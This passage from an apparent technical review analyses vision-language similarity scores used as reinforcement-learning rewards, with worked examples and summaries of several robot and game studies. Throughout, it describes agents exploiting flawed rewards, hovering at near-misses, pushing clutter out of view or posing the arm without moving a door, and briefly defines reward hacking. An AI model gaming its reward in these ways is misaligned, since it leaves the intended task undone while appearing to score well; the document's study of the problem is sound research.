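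Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that CLIP needs images resembling the photographs it learned from. That is plausible, but they designed the textured version to look more like "a car at the peak of a mountain", so it may have helped by matching the words better. They added no textures to CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The reward peaked with the pole upright and the agents succeeded, so realism is evidently not always necessary.

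### How clutter lowers a score

Zhou and colleagues give a mathematical reason why clutter could lower a text-goal reward even as the task advances. Split the image embedding into a part $S$ that reflects the task and a part $N$ that reflects clutter. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, $N$ is probably almost perpendicular to both $S$ and the instruction $t$. If $t$ has length 1, the score is then

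$$\cos(S+N,\,t) = \frac{S\cdot t}{\sqrt{\|S\|^2 + \|N\|^2}}$$

The clutter does not appear in the numerator, but it makes the whole embedding longer and so reduces the cosine. Let $S$ have length 1 and $N$ have length 0.4. The denominator is $\sqrt{1.16} \approx 1.077$, so the clutter lowers every score by about 7%. With the scores from the earlier cup example, this gives:

| State | Clear table | Cluttered table |
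|---|---|---|
| Cup on plate | 0.310 | 0.288 |
| Cup beside plate | 0.290 | 0.269 |

A success on a cluttered table scores slightly lower than a near miss on a clear one. If clutter comes into view while the robot is working, the score can fall even though the cup is getting closer to the plate.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that this explains why the CLIP score fluctuates in their expert run, though the arm covering the button might explain it equally well. The assumption about directions also fails for some distractors. Adding a second plate to the table changes the image embedding in a direction that is not perpendicular to the embedding of an instruction that mentions a plate, so it might raise the score.

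### Nuisances that stay fixed during an episode

Suppose the lamp is off for a whole episode, which lowers every score by 0.04. A fixed threshold may now reject the success, as in the earlier cup example. But the margin is unchanged, and an agent rewarded by the change in score at each step gets the same rewards as it would with the lamp on.

An agent rewarded with the score itself loses 0.04 per step in dim light. If every episode lasts 50 steps, its total reward falls by 2.0 whatever it does, so the best behaviour stays the same. If episodes end on success, an agent that stalls collects reward for more steps than one that finishes, so brighter light makes stalling more attractive and dimmer light makes it less attractive.

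Li and colleagues found that rewarding the change in DiTaR's score worked better than rewarding the score itself. Agents learned faster on tasks such as opening a tap and pushing a cube, though not on turning a dial. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the sense of direction that a change provides. Their comparison does not show how much of the gain, if any, came from cancelling a constant shift.

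The cancellation is also only approximate when the nuisance does more than add a constant. Clutter scales the scores, which reduces the margin from 0.020 to 0.019 in the example above, and a badly placed camera can remove the margin. The plain MountainCar graphics distorted the slope of the reward even though they were the same in every image the agent saw, and taking differences between steps cannot correct a slope with the wrong sign.

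Nuisances that change mid-episode are worse for step-to-step rewards. If the lamp goes out while the robot is carrying the cup, the agent receives −0.04 for that step, twice the size of the +0.02 for moving the cup onto the plate. Switching the camera every five steps would produce such jumps throughout the run. If the jumps are unrelated to the agent's actions, they average out over many episodes, but the agent needs more experience to detect a small difference in reward.

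### Nuisances that the agent controls

A robot can push a distractor off the table, cover an object with its arm or move a camera mounted on its wrist, though it cannot switch off the lamp. Averaging over episodes does not remove the effects on the similarity score, because they result from the agent's own actions. Training reinforces the actions that raise the score, as it does with any other source of reward.

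In the clutter example, an agent with the cup beside the plate scores 0.269. Placing the cup on the plate raises the score to 0.288, while pushing the clutter out of view instead raises it to 0.290. Doing both scores highest, at 0.310, but an agent that learns by trial and error may find the push first, because sweeping an arm clumsily is easier than placing the cup accurately.

The kitchen drawer example shows how the robot's own arm can change which states receive high reward. In the same invented split as before, the scene accounts for 0.90 of the goal image, the drawer for 0.04 and the arm's position for 0.06. The matching background again cancels out, but the arm's effect depends on where it was in the goal image.

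| State | Photograph without the arm | Photograph with the arm at the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer open, arm out of view | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Drawer open, arm at the drawer | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Drawer shut, arm at the drawer | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Drawer shut, arm out of view | 1.00 | 0.94 |

With the first photograph, the robot's score starts at 0.96 and drops by 0.06 as soon as it reaches for the drawer, and it has to go through this drop before it can score higher. If it receives the score at every step and needs 20 steps to shut the drawer and withdraw, finishing earns a higher total than staying still only when more than 50 steps remain. An agent that explores with small movements would mostly learn to keep its arm out of the camera's view.

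The second photograph creates the opposite problem. Moving the arm to the drawer raises the score by 0.06, and shutting the drawer raises it by only another 0.04, so the robot can get more than half of the available improvement from its pose alone. Rewarding changes in score doesn't fix this, because moving the arm does change the score.

Covering an object can work in the same way. Tu and colleagues show an arm blocking one camera's view of a stack of cubes. If a gap between the cup and the plate lowers the score, an arm that hides the gap may raise it. Covering an object can also lower the score, as in the earlier example where the gripper hid the cup.

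A wrist camera's view depends almost entirely on the arm's pose. CLIP's embeddings group so strongly by viewpoint that similarity to a goal image from this camera would probably reward the robot for returning to the pose in the photograph, whether or not the object is in place. This may be useful guidance for a grasping task up to the last centimetre.

Recordings of successful runs cannot reveal the problem, because the wrist reaches the right pose as the task ends. In the real-robot tests by Tu and colleagues, estimates from the wrist camera were nearly as accurate as those from the fixed camera, with average errors of 0.107 and 0.104, but the demonstrations contained no failures. A direct test would put the wrist in its final pose with the object missing and compare the score with that of a real success.

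### Goal images and captions

A goal photograph contains a particular value for every detail: this light, this arm position, this lamp. A departure from any of them lowers the score. Suppose the task is finished and some irrelevant change has moved the image embedding a distance $d$ from that of the photograph. For embeddings of length 1, the score is

$$1 - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

so a distance of 0.28 costs about 0.04. The direction of the change makes no difference.

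With a caption, the effect on the score depends on the direction of the change. By the earlier formula for the margin, a change of the same length in a random direction typically raises or lowers the score by about 0.011. The caption "a closed drawer" doesn't specify a position for the arm or the lamp, and the score has no built-in peak at one arrangement of them.

The caption's margin is usually smaller too, so the nuisance's effect should be compared with the margin. In the illustrations so far, the goal image has a margin of 0.04 and the nuisance lowers its score by 0.04, while the caption has a margin of 0.02 and the nuisance shifts its score by 0.011. The caption does better only because its margin is larger than a random direction would give. It loses this advantage for left and right, where ordinary captions do no better than chance.

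Captions also distinguish fewer states than goal images do. A cup in the middle of the plate and a cup near its rim both match "a cup on a plate", and there is no reason to prefer one. But the caption is equally false whether the cup is 2 cm from the plate or 20 cm away. Nothing in the caption would make the closer cup score higher, so any difference in score has to come from how the encoder happens to represent the pictures. A goal image distinguishes the two because it shows where the cup should be.

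Some experiments suggest that incidental detail in goal images is a practical problem. Zhou and colleagues used goal images for the intermediate stages of their tasks, either frames from the simulator or images that an AI model generated from the written subgoals. Agents learned at least as well with the generated images, though less steadily. They suspect that the simulator frames contained details irrelevant to the instruction, but the two sets of images also differed in other ways that could explain the result.

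Another approach is to leave background details, such as lamps and wallpaper, out of the goal. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent a mask that marks which pixels belong to the target object. Agents reached the right object 99.9% of the time, both for objects from training and for new ones. A mask gives little information about whether the gripper has a firm hold, so it suits reaching for an object better than checking a grasp.

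### When ignoring changes becomes harmful

A reward that gave every image the same score would pass every test that changes only the viewpoint, lighting, background or distractors. Low sensitivity to these changes is useful only if the encoder stays sensitive to the condition that decides success, and training for either property can weaken the other.

In the lighting example, suppose that retraining cuts lighting's share from 0.06 to 0.006 and the deciding relation's share from 0.04 to 0.002. Dimming the lamp now hardly affects the score. But the near-miss in the original light scores 0.998 and the success in new light scores 0.994, so the near-miss still ranks above the success. Retraining has increased lighting's share from 1.5 times the relation's share to 3 times.

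To make an encoder ignore a change, researchers usually train it to treat altered copies of the same material as equivalent. Yang and colleagues crop each clip at random and alter its colours, so two clips from the same moment may show the scene at different sizes and positions. This training should help when someone bumps the camera, but it may hurt when the task is to push a cube to an unmarked spot on a bare table, because moving the cube and moving the frame can look much the same.

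In principle, an encoder trained with cropping could still detect the final push of the peg into the hole. Cropping shifts the peg and hole together, while the push moves only the peg, so the encoder could ignore the common shift and still register the gap between them. But an encoder can also succeed at the training task by recording positions only coarsely, and for a peg seven pixels wide, an error of one or two pixels is enough to confuse nearly inserted with inserted. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have trouble with small changes in contact and with grasp stability. They attribute this to the limits of colour images, so it is not evidence that cropping caused the problem.

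The choice of alterations can limit the harm. Yang and colleagues also mirror some of their videos, but they mirror all clips from the same video together, so the model never learns to treat a scene and its mirror image as equivalent, which would make it confuse left with right. They also use clips played backwards as non-matching examples, so the model has to detect the direction of movement.

Whether colour is relevant depends on the task. One of the real tasks in Tu and colleagues' study is to put a cup on the plate of the same colour. An encoder that ignored colour would work well under a tinted lamp, but it would give the same score whichever plate the robot chose.

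## Reinforcement learning with similarity rewards

In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions determine which images the encoder scores, whereas researchers chose the images in the tests so far. Training pushes the agent towards whatever scores highest, so a near-miss that is rare in recordings can become the state where the agent spends most of its time. The agent's behaviour also depends on factors the score leaves out, such as how difficult the last movement is and what happens if it fails.

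### When hovering is the best policy

In an invented example, the gripper that hovers over a block receives the similarity score as its reward at every step. Hovering scores 0.96, a block in the gripper 1.00 and a knocked-over block 0.90. With a discount factor of 0.99, a score $s$ that lasts forever gives a discounted return of $s/(1-0.99) = 100s$.

| State | Score per step | Total if it lasts forever | Total if success ends the episode |
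|---|---|---|---|
| Block in the gripper | 1.00 | 100 | 1 |
| Hovering | 0.96 | 96 | 96 |
| Block knocked over | 0.90 | 90 | 90 |

The ranking is correct, since success scores highest. But the robot can't simply choose success. It can only try to grasp, which works with some probability $p$ and otherwise knocks the block over. Ignoring the time an attempt takes, trying pays only if

$$100p + 90(1-p) > 96, \quad\text{so}\quad p > 0.6$$

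A robot that grasps correctly half the time does better by never grasping. If success scores $s$, the near-miss $n$ and the failed attempt $f$, the condition is

$$p > \frac{n-f}{s-f}$$

The discount factor cancels out, so the 60% threshold is the same for a more patient agent. The robot would need a success rate above 20% if hovering scored 0.92, and above 90% if it scored 0.99.

Some failed attempts leave the block standing, and the robot can go back to hovering and try again, losing almost no reward. It gains 4 if it succeeds and loses 6 if it knocks the block over, so trying raises its expected reward if successes are more than 1.5 times as common as knocked-over blocks.

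A robot rarely manages that early in training. Suppose its attempts succeed 10% of the time and knock the block over 30% of the time. The average attempt then changes the total by 0.1 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = −1.4. Training therefore makes attempts rarer, and the robot loses the practice that would have made it better. With a true reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else, a clumsy attempt would carry no penalty beyond losing the chance to try again.

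If success ends the episode, even a robot that never misses gives up a reward of 96 to get 1. Rewarding the change in score fixes this, as in the earlier cup example, but an attempt still raises the expected reward only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. Success adds 0.04 and knocking over the block subtracts 0.06, so the condition is $0.04p > 0.06(1-p)$, as before.

The rule for ending an episode can also make a poor reward look good. CartPole normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward, even a constant one, would teach the agent to keep the pole up. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this rule, so their success on CartPole reflects the CLIP score.

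### Robots that stopped short

In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) documented near-miss behaviour in two Meta-World tasks. They trained an agent using the similarity between the camera image and the instruction as a reward, then plotted the path of its gripper next to an expert's. In the window-closing task, the expert pushes the handle, but the agent moved its gripper close to the window without ever touching the handle. In the door-opening task, the expert pulls the handle, but the agent left the door shut and moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door.

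It is unclear whether the agent was also rewarded for real success. According to the text, it learned from similarity alone, but the figure's caption also mentions a sparse task reward. This hardly matters for the door, because the agent never succeeded during training and so would never have received the task reward.

The door result resembles the earlier drawer example, where moving the arm into its final pose earned part of the score without moving the drawer. However, the door reward used a text goal, and the instruction specifies no pose. Fu and colleagues describe the arm as stuck in the right corner, so that spot may have scored high for reasons unrelated to open doors. The plots show positions but not the scores at the stopping points. The near-miss may have earned more reward than success would have, as in the hovering example, or the agent may never have found the path to success.

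Fu and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to the difference between the encoder's training images and the simulator's images. They expect larger models to reduce the errors but not eliminate them.

### Three games in which similarity rewards did harm

Huang and colleagues ran the largest negative test, in the three games whose recordings they had also altered. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent followed 97 handwritten instructions. In Minigrid, it had to touch at least three objects in a set order in a nine-room maze. In Crafter, it followed a fixed list of instructions that led towards mining a diamond. The agent received both the similarity reward and the game's own reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

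The experiments compared two similarity rewards, both based on fine-tuned encoders. Pixl2R scores the latest frame, while ELLM- scores the change over a stretch of the agent's trajectory. All agents trained with PPO. For comparison, one agent had only the game's reward, and another also had DEIR, which rewards seeing unfamiliar things regardless of the instructions. Each agent's score combines its success rates on the individual instructions, so an agent can't do well by repeating one easy task.

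| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

The agents with similarity rewards scored 49% and 41% below DEIR on average, but the gap varied widely between games. For Pixl2R, it was 18% in Montezuma's Revenge, 52% in Crafter and 78% in Minigrid.

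DEIR is a demanding comparison because games with rare rewards require exploration. The comparison with no added reward is stronger evidence against similarity rewards. Pixl2R halved plain PPO's score in Minigrid and reduced it by 44% in Crafter. With exploration held constant, adding a similarity reward to DEIR also lowered the Minigrid score, from 55.5 to 17.3 or 30.9. The small gains in Montezuma's Revenge are within the variation between runs.

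The researchers also mapped where the agents received rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to fetch a key and leave the room, agents received rewards across much of the room, including for falling off cliffs. Agents tended to settle for the easiest rewarded actions, such as walking in a certain direction, and to neglect those that require precise timing.

The largest drop in score occurred in Minigrid, where the reward model produced false negatives as well as false positives. The rewards often came only after the agent had reached the goal. Huang and colleagues count these late rewards as false negatives and attribute them to the game's abstract graphics.

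Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions hindered the agent in Crafter. Players have to react to events, and the fixed list of instructions did not cover what to do when a zombie attacks. Even a perfect reward for following the instructions might have lowered the score, and the study did not include one for Crafter. The result is still a reason for caution about offline tests, because the CLIP-based reward models had reached a precision of 0.98 in Crafter.

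### Planting the errors on purpose

Huang and colleagues built simulated reward models that read the agent's position directly from the game, to compare the harm from false positives and false negatives. One experiment started from a perfect version of Pixl2R. They created false negatives by removing a percentage of the rewards for true subgoals, and false positives by adding a one-off reward of 0.1, a tenth of a true reward, to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false positives lowered the final score more.

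The same percentage produces different amounts of error. In a game with 100 subgoals and 2,000 other states, for example, a 20% rate removes 20 points of reward across 20 subgoals but adds 40 points across 400 other states. This imbalance may be realistic, since a game has many more ways to fail than to succeed. But the result can't show that one false positive does more harm than one false negative of the same size. Showing that would require adding and removing the same total reward.

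The other experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with five runs for each setup. Most agents also received RND, another exploration bonus for unfamiliar screens. The learning score rises with the number of wins during training, so agents that learn sooner score higher.

| Added rewards | Learning score | Agents reaching the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0% |
| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
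| RND | 0.550 | 100% |
| RND and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND and small rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND and instruction rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The small rewards near each target most resemble a similarity reward that credits near-misses. The agent received them when it entered a circle around the target, and they followed the correct order of instructions, but they still reduced the learning score from 0.608 to 0.183. The standard deviation was 0.187, so the runs differed widely.

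When the order no longer mattered, agents fixated on the last instruction, to walk left to the door, and went there without the key. Carrying out every instruction would still have earned the most reward, but the agents rarely discovered this within the time limit.

Huang and colleagues treat the agent with RND alone as a case where the instruction reward consists entirely of false negatives. Losing all the true rewards reduced the learning score only from 0.608 to 0.550, a much smaller drop than false positives caused. This is better evidence than the experiment with percentages because it compares false positives with the most extreme case of false negatives.

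However, this conclusion depends on RND, which could solve the task without instructions. Without RND, losing the instruction rewards reduced the share of agents reaching the exit from 100% to 0%, and false positives cannot reduce it further. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that false positives are more harmful when the agent has another way to find the goal.

### The argument from overestimates

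Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, borrowed from Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. The starting point is a heuristic $h(s)$, an estimate of how much reward the best agent could still collect from state $s$. The method adds this estimate to the reward and makes the agent more short-sighted:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\beta)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \beta\gamma$$

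Here $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$, the heuristic has no effect. At lower values, the agent relies on the heuristic instead of looking far ahead.

The performance gap is the difference between the true value of the best policy and that of the trained one. It splits into regret and bias. Regret comes from failing to find the best policy for the altered reward, and Cheng and colleagues express it as a sum of the shortfalls of the individual actions. Bias comes from solving the altered problem in place of the original. Huang and colleagues leave regret to the training algorithm and consider only the bias, which has the upper bound

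$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t\ge1}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\right)$$

$V^*$ is the true value of a state, and $\tilde V^*$ is its value under the altered reward. The left-hand sum follows the path of the best policy $\pi^*$ and grows when $h$ is too low. The right-hand sum follows the trained agent's path and grows when $h$ is too high.

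A heuristic is pessimistic if, in every state, looking one step ahead with some action gives at least as high an estimate as the heuristic itself:

$$\max_a \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big) \ge h(s)$$

In that case $h$ never exceeds $\tilde V^*$, so the right-hand sum is zero or negative and only the left-hand sum can add to the bound. A single overestimate can break the condition. Huang and colleagues argue that the problem then gets worse, because an agent attracted to overestimated states visits more of them. They conclude that false positives, unlike false negatives, raise the bound and may therefore slow learning.

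The feedback is plausible, and the agents that headed for the door without the key behaved that way, but the mathematics does not support the general conclusion. An upper bound limits how large the gap can be. It doesn't measure the gap or the training time. The appendix calls the bias from false positives unbounded, although with a single true reward of 1, the gap can never exceed 1.

False negatives can also violate pessimism. Suppose the cup is two steps from the plate, with a correct estimate of 0.98, and the state one step closer wrongly gets 0. Looking ahead to that state gives 0, while staying put gives 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.97. Both are below 0.98, although no estimate is too high. False negatives also increase the left-hand sum directly.

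Breaking pessimism does not always raise the bound either. Adding 0.1 to a perfect heuristic in every state makes every estimate too high, so the condition fails everywhere. But if episodes never end, the agent receives the same extra reward at every step, whatever it does, so the best policy stays the same. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the left-hand sum falls by 0.198 and the right-hand sum rises by 0.198, so the bound does not change.

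Another problem is that the theory and the training procedure use different discounts. Suppose a gripper is four steps from success and has a correct estimate of 0.96. In the theory's short-sighted version, with $\beta = 0.5$, finishing is worth 0.96 and hovering forever is worth only 0.94. The published training algorithm adds the similarity reward but, as written, keeps the ordinary discount $\gamma$. Hovering forever would then be worth about 47.5, while finishing would be worth less than 3 if success ends the episode.

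The study's similarity systems limit this by capping the reward for each instruction. But the example shows that an agent can stall at a near-miss even when the score accurately estimates its value. The problem in that case is how the rewards add up, not an overestimated score.

### Poses, apps and household objects

Similarity rewards have also worked, sometimes as the only reward. Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, each described in one sentence. A trajectory counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the 100 steps. One author judged 100 trajectories for each task.

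The success rate was 100% for kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, standing with raised arms and doing the splits. It was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg. The researchers note that standing on one leg may be physically impossible because the humanoid has round feet.

They suspect that CLIP could not distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing. If so, standing would earn almost the full reward, while trying to cross the arms might make the humanoid lose its balance. The comparison between raised and crossed arms is informative because the simulator, encoder and scoring method were the same. Raised arms change the figure's outline, while crossed arms stay in front of the body. The poses may also differ in physical difficulty, but the study had no true reward for crossing arms that could test this.

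The images also affected the success rate for kneeling, which was 36% with the original graphics. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%.

Model size had an even sharper effect. With three smaller CLIP models, the humanoid never learned to kneel. With the largest, it succeeded in every trajectory. Yet the quality of the reward on labelled images improved smoothly with size. Rocamonde and colleagues measured it by the correlation $\rho$ between the CLIP score and a label of 1 for kneeling and 0 for everything else, converted into a distance:

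$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and about 0.71 for no correlation. It depends on the average margin relative to the spread of all the scores, so a few high-scoring failures hardly affect it, even though an agent in training searches for those states.

The hovering example may explain the sudden jump. As the margin grows, the success rate needed to make an attempt worthwhile falls gradually, but the best policy switches all at once when the agent's own success rate exceeds that threshold. This is only a conjecture. The experiment covered four models, with two training runs each, and the smallest also differed in architecture and training data.

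Baumli and colleagues tested objects instead of poses. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen through the agent's eyes, the agent had to find an object, lift one, or place one near another. On a simulated Android phone, it had to open the right app, first from ten common ones and then from a set with fifty more. The agent learned only from the yes/no reward derived from CLIP, and the researchers used the true reward only for evaluation.

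The true reward rose with the similarity reward, including on goals that the agent had not trained on. Increasing the reward model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved its precision and recall on recorded trajectories, as well as the agent's true performance. In Playhouse, unlike in Crafter, better results on recordings coincided with better agent performance.

A steady gap remained between the similarity reward and the true reward, so the agents continued to collect false positives. Baumli and colleagues report no reward hacking within their training budget, where reward hacking means the true reward falls while the similarity reward keeps rising. This definition would exclude an agent that learned early to hover and never improved, because its true reward would stay flat.

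The yes/no reward gives the agent no reason to stay just below the threshold, because states there earn nothing. A near-miss above the threshold can still earn more than success if the agent reaches it sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.61 after 50. A near-miss reached in 10 steps would therefore earn more than success reached in 50 if it triggered the reward more than about 67% of the time and success always did.

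The tasks also left room for error, because an object only had to be placed near another. In a task that requires a cup to be on a plate, leaving the cup near the plate is a failure.

The wording of the goals also mattered. On the phone, goals that described the finished state, such as a screenshot of the app on Android, produced better agents than commands to open the app. The researchers suggest this is because captions on the web usually describe what a picture shows and seldom give instructions.

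### Similarity as an extra reward

Zhang and colleagues added Reward-Zero's similarity reward to the existing handmade dense reward for a four-legged robot that had to walk to a target. They trained one agent with the similarity reward and one without it. Over two million steps, the agent with the similarity reward had a higher success rate and more stable training.

According to the abstract, the method also brings gains in robotic manipulation, but the published comparison with the handmade reward covers only the walking task. Walking to a target changes much of the image, and a robot that stops slightly too early can usually take another step. No agent was trained on similarity alone, so the experiment shows that the score can help a working reward but not whether it could guide the robot by itself.

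It is also unclear which part of the reward helped. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight of the completion bonus and found that 0.1 worked better than 0.05 or 0.2. If the potential cannot exceed 0.28, as calculated earlier, the bonus at the highest weight is at most about 0.003 per step. Unless they rescaled the scores, differences that small seem unlikely to explain the results, and variation between training runs is a simpler explanation.

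### Why the results differ

| Study | What success changes in the image | Other reward during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocamonde and colleagues | Usually the outline of the whole body | None | Five of eight poses at 100% |
| Baumli and colleagues | The position of an object, or the whole phone screen | None | True reward rose, but a gap remained |
| Zhang and colleagues | The position of the robot | Handmade dense reward | Better than the handmade reward alone |
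| Fu and colleagues | A door or window moves | At most a reward for success | Gripper stopped without moving the handle |
| Huang and colleagues | A small change in a game, after a long sequence of actions | 1 at the goal | Usually worse than no added reward |

The size of the visible change explains part of the pattern. A kneeling humanoid looks different from a standing one at a glance, but crossed arms alter only a small part of the picture. Size can't be the whole explanation, since an open door is easy to tell from a closed one and the agent still left the door shut.

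Whether a task requires contact with an object also matters. A humanoid learning to kneel moves its own body, and each small movement changes the image. A door stays still until the gripper grasps the handle, so the agent can change the image a lot by moving its arm without making any progress. An accurate score for the open door therefore helps little unless the reward also leads the agent to the handle.

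Long tasks create more opportunities for error. Huang and colleagues excluded CartPole, MountainCar, the humanoid and Meta-World from their tests because those tasks are short, and chose games in which errors can accumulate, so their results don't contradict the humanoid results. They also point out that some earlier successes had easier conditions. One similarity reward worked on separate parts of Montezuma's Revenge but worked less well on the full game. ELLM, the system from which ELLM- derives, relied on a hard-coded reward that used the game's true state.

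Having a true reward as well does not by itself determine whether an agent succeeds. The agents in the three games had one and did badly, and a reward given only at the goal can't correct an agent that never gets there. Both successes without a true reward involved short tasks.

The way in which the true reward is paid also matters. Fu and colleagues write the combined reward as

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho\, r_t^{\text{similarity}}$$

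where $\rho$ is now the weight of the similarity reward. In the hovering example with $\rho = 1$, suppose the task reward is 1 at every step while the robot holds the block. Success is then worth 200, and a robot that succeeds in more than about 5% of its attempts should try. If the task reward comes only once, success is worth 101 and the robot needs about 55%. If success also ends the episode, it earns 2 against 96 for hovering.

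Lowering the weight helps in that last case. At $\rho = 0.01$, success earns 1.01 and hovering earns 0.96, so a robot that can finish reliably does better by finishing. But a robot early in training that knocks the block over in most attempts would still learn to hover. A dense handmade reward like the one in the walking task avoids more of this problem, because it can reward real progress long before the robot first succeeds.

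The studies also used different standards of success. Rocamonde and colleagues and Baumli and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from similarity at all, while Huang and colleagues tested whether it learned more than an agent that was already exploring. RoboCLIP adds little on this point because, according to Rocamonde and colleagues, its robot results come mainly from video demonstrations, with only basic results for written goals.

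## Experiments that alter the similarity score

Researchers can test what causes false positives by altering the similarity score. If removing a factor makes false positives rarer, that factor was contributing to them. For example, if a near-miss scores high because its background matches the goal, removing the background should help the success outrank it. A failed correction is weaker evidence that the factor doesn't matter, because the correction may have removed too little of it. Most of these experiments measure accuracy or learning instead of counting false positives, and several change more than one part of the score at once.

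### Removing what two captions have in common

The projection of Rocamonde and colleagues, which they call goal-baseline regularization, targets the parts of an image that have nothing to do with the goal. Let $g$ and $b$ be the unit embeddings of the goal and baseline captions, $s$ that of the image, and $L$ the line through $g$ and $b$. The reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\big\|^2$$

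At a strength of $\alpha = 0$, this is the ordinary cosine. If $p$ is the distance from the image to the goal caption along the line and $q$ the distance across it, the formula becomes

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^2 + (1-\alpha)^2 q^2\big)$$

so the projection leaves $p$ alone and shrinks the effect of $q$.

An invented example in two dimensions shows what this can do. Suppose that the relation between cup and plate moves the embedding along the line and the lighting moves it across. (Real images are much further from their captions than this, but a constant extra distance across the line would lower both scores equally.)

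| State | $p$ | $q$ | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, dim light | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.954 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Near-miss, good light | 0.24 | 0 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 |

The near-miss wins without the projection and loses at half strength.

Suppose instead that the encoder represents the relation in a direction perpendicular to the line. The first row could then describe a near-miss in good light, and the projection would raise its score from 0.954 to 0.999, matching that of a real success. If pooling has removed the relation, the success and the near-miss have the same $s$, so no formula that uses only $s$ can distinguish them.

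At full strength, as long as the images fall short of the goal caption along the line, their ranking depends only on $s\cdot g - s\cdot b$, the similarity to the goal minus the similarity to the baseline. A similar subtraction on Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's left-right photographs, of a "right" caption from a "left" caption, removes everything the captions share. Accuracy with ordinary phrasings still stayed near chance, although the image embeddings contained the answer, so shared content can't be the main obstacle there.

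Rocamonde and colleagues found that projection at intermediate strengths brought the reward for kneeling closer to human labels for all four sizes of CLIP, especially the smaller ones. So irrelevant content was part of the problem, although a few near-misses with high scores would hardly affect this measure of agreement.

They also trained the humanoid on its eight poses with $\alpha = 0$, so the two poses that failed completely, crossed arms and standing on one leg, have no published result with the projection. More work on prompts and settings brought no major improvement on these poses, but the paper does not specify whether this included changing $\alpha$. They trained only the CartPole and MountainCar agents with the projection.

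### Subtracting the first frame

A score can also leave out the scene by comparing changes. One way to write this is

$$\big(f(o_t) - f(o_0)\big)\cdot\big(h(l) - h(l^-)\big)$$

where $o_0$ is the first frame and $l^-$ an inverse prompt, such as "close the drawer" for the instruction "open the drawer". ZeST, from *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, works along these lines in the version used by Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*.

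With the scalar product above, subtracting the first frame shifts every score in an episode by the same amount, so a near-miss that outranked the success still does. The subtraction mainly helps when one threshold has to work across episodes with different lighting. A cosine would change the ranking because it divides by the size of the change in the image, but early in an episode that change is tiny and mostly noise. Reward-Zero's first-frame penalty instead rewards any visible change. The inverse prompt does affect the ranking, but it amounts to a full-strength projection with the opposite goal as the baseline and fails in the same cases.

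Adeniji and colleagues plotted three scores along expert episodes in RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. One was ZeST, which subtracts the first frame, and another came from InternVideo, a video model. The third came from R3M, whose scoring network takes the first frame, the current frame and the instruction, and was trained to give higher scores later in a video. All three were very noisy and none rose smoothly, although R3M followed progress best. A static background can't explain the noise that remains in ZeST after the subtraction. The plots don't include ZeST without the subtraction, so it is unclear how much it helped.

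Adeniji and colleagues concluded that an agent was unlikely to reach a stable solution by optimising such a score. They used R3M only for pretraining, with a weight of 0.1 alongside an exploration bonus weighted 0.9, and then trained the agents on the true task reward. These agents outperformed agents trained from scratch, and did about as well as or better than agents pretrained with the exploration bonus alone. A false positive does relatively little harm here, because training on the true reward later corrects it.

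### Projecting onto the path from start to goal

MARVL, the method of Zhou and colleagues, applies a similar projection to both images and text. For a direction $d$, it is

$$P_d(x) = \Big(\alpha\,\frac{dd^\top}{\|d\|^2} + (1-\alpha)I\Big)x$$

For text, $d$ runs from a baseline such as "robot arm" to a subtask such as "robot press button". For images, it runs from the first frame to a picture of the finished subtask. If the change since the first frame consists of $c\,d$ along this direction and $\epsilon$ across it, the projected image embedding is

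$$e' = e_{\text{start}} + c\,d + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

The reward is its cosine similarity with the projected text. Zhou and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.8$, which shrinks changes perpendicular to the direction to a fifth of their length and improves the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in squared lengths, by a factor of 25.

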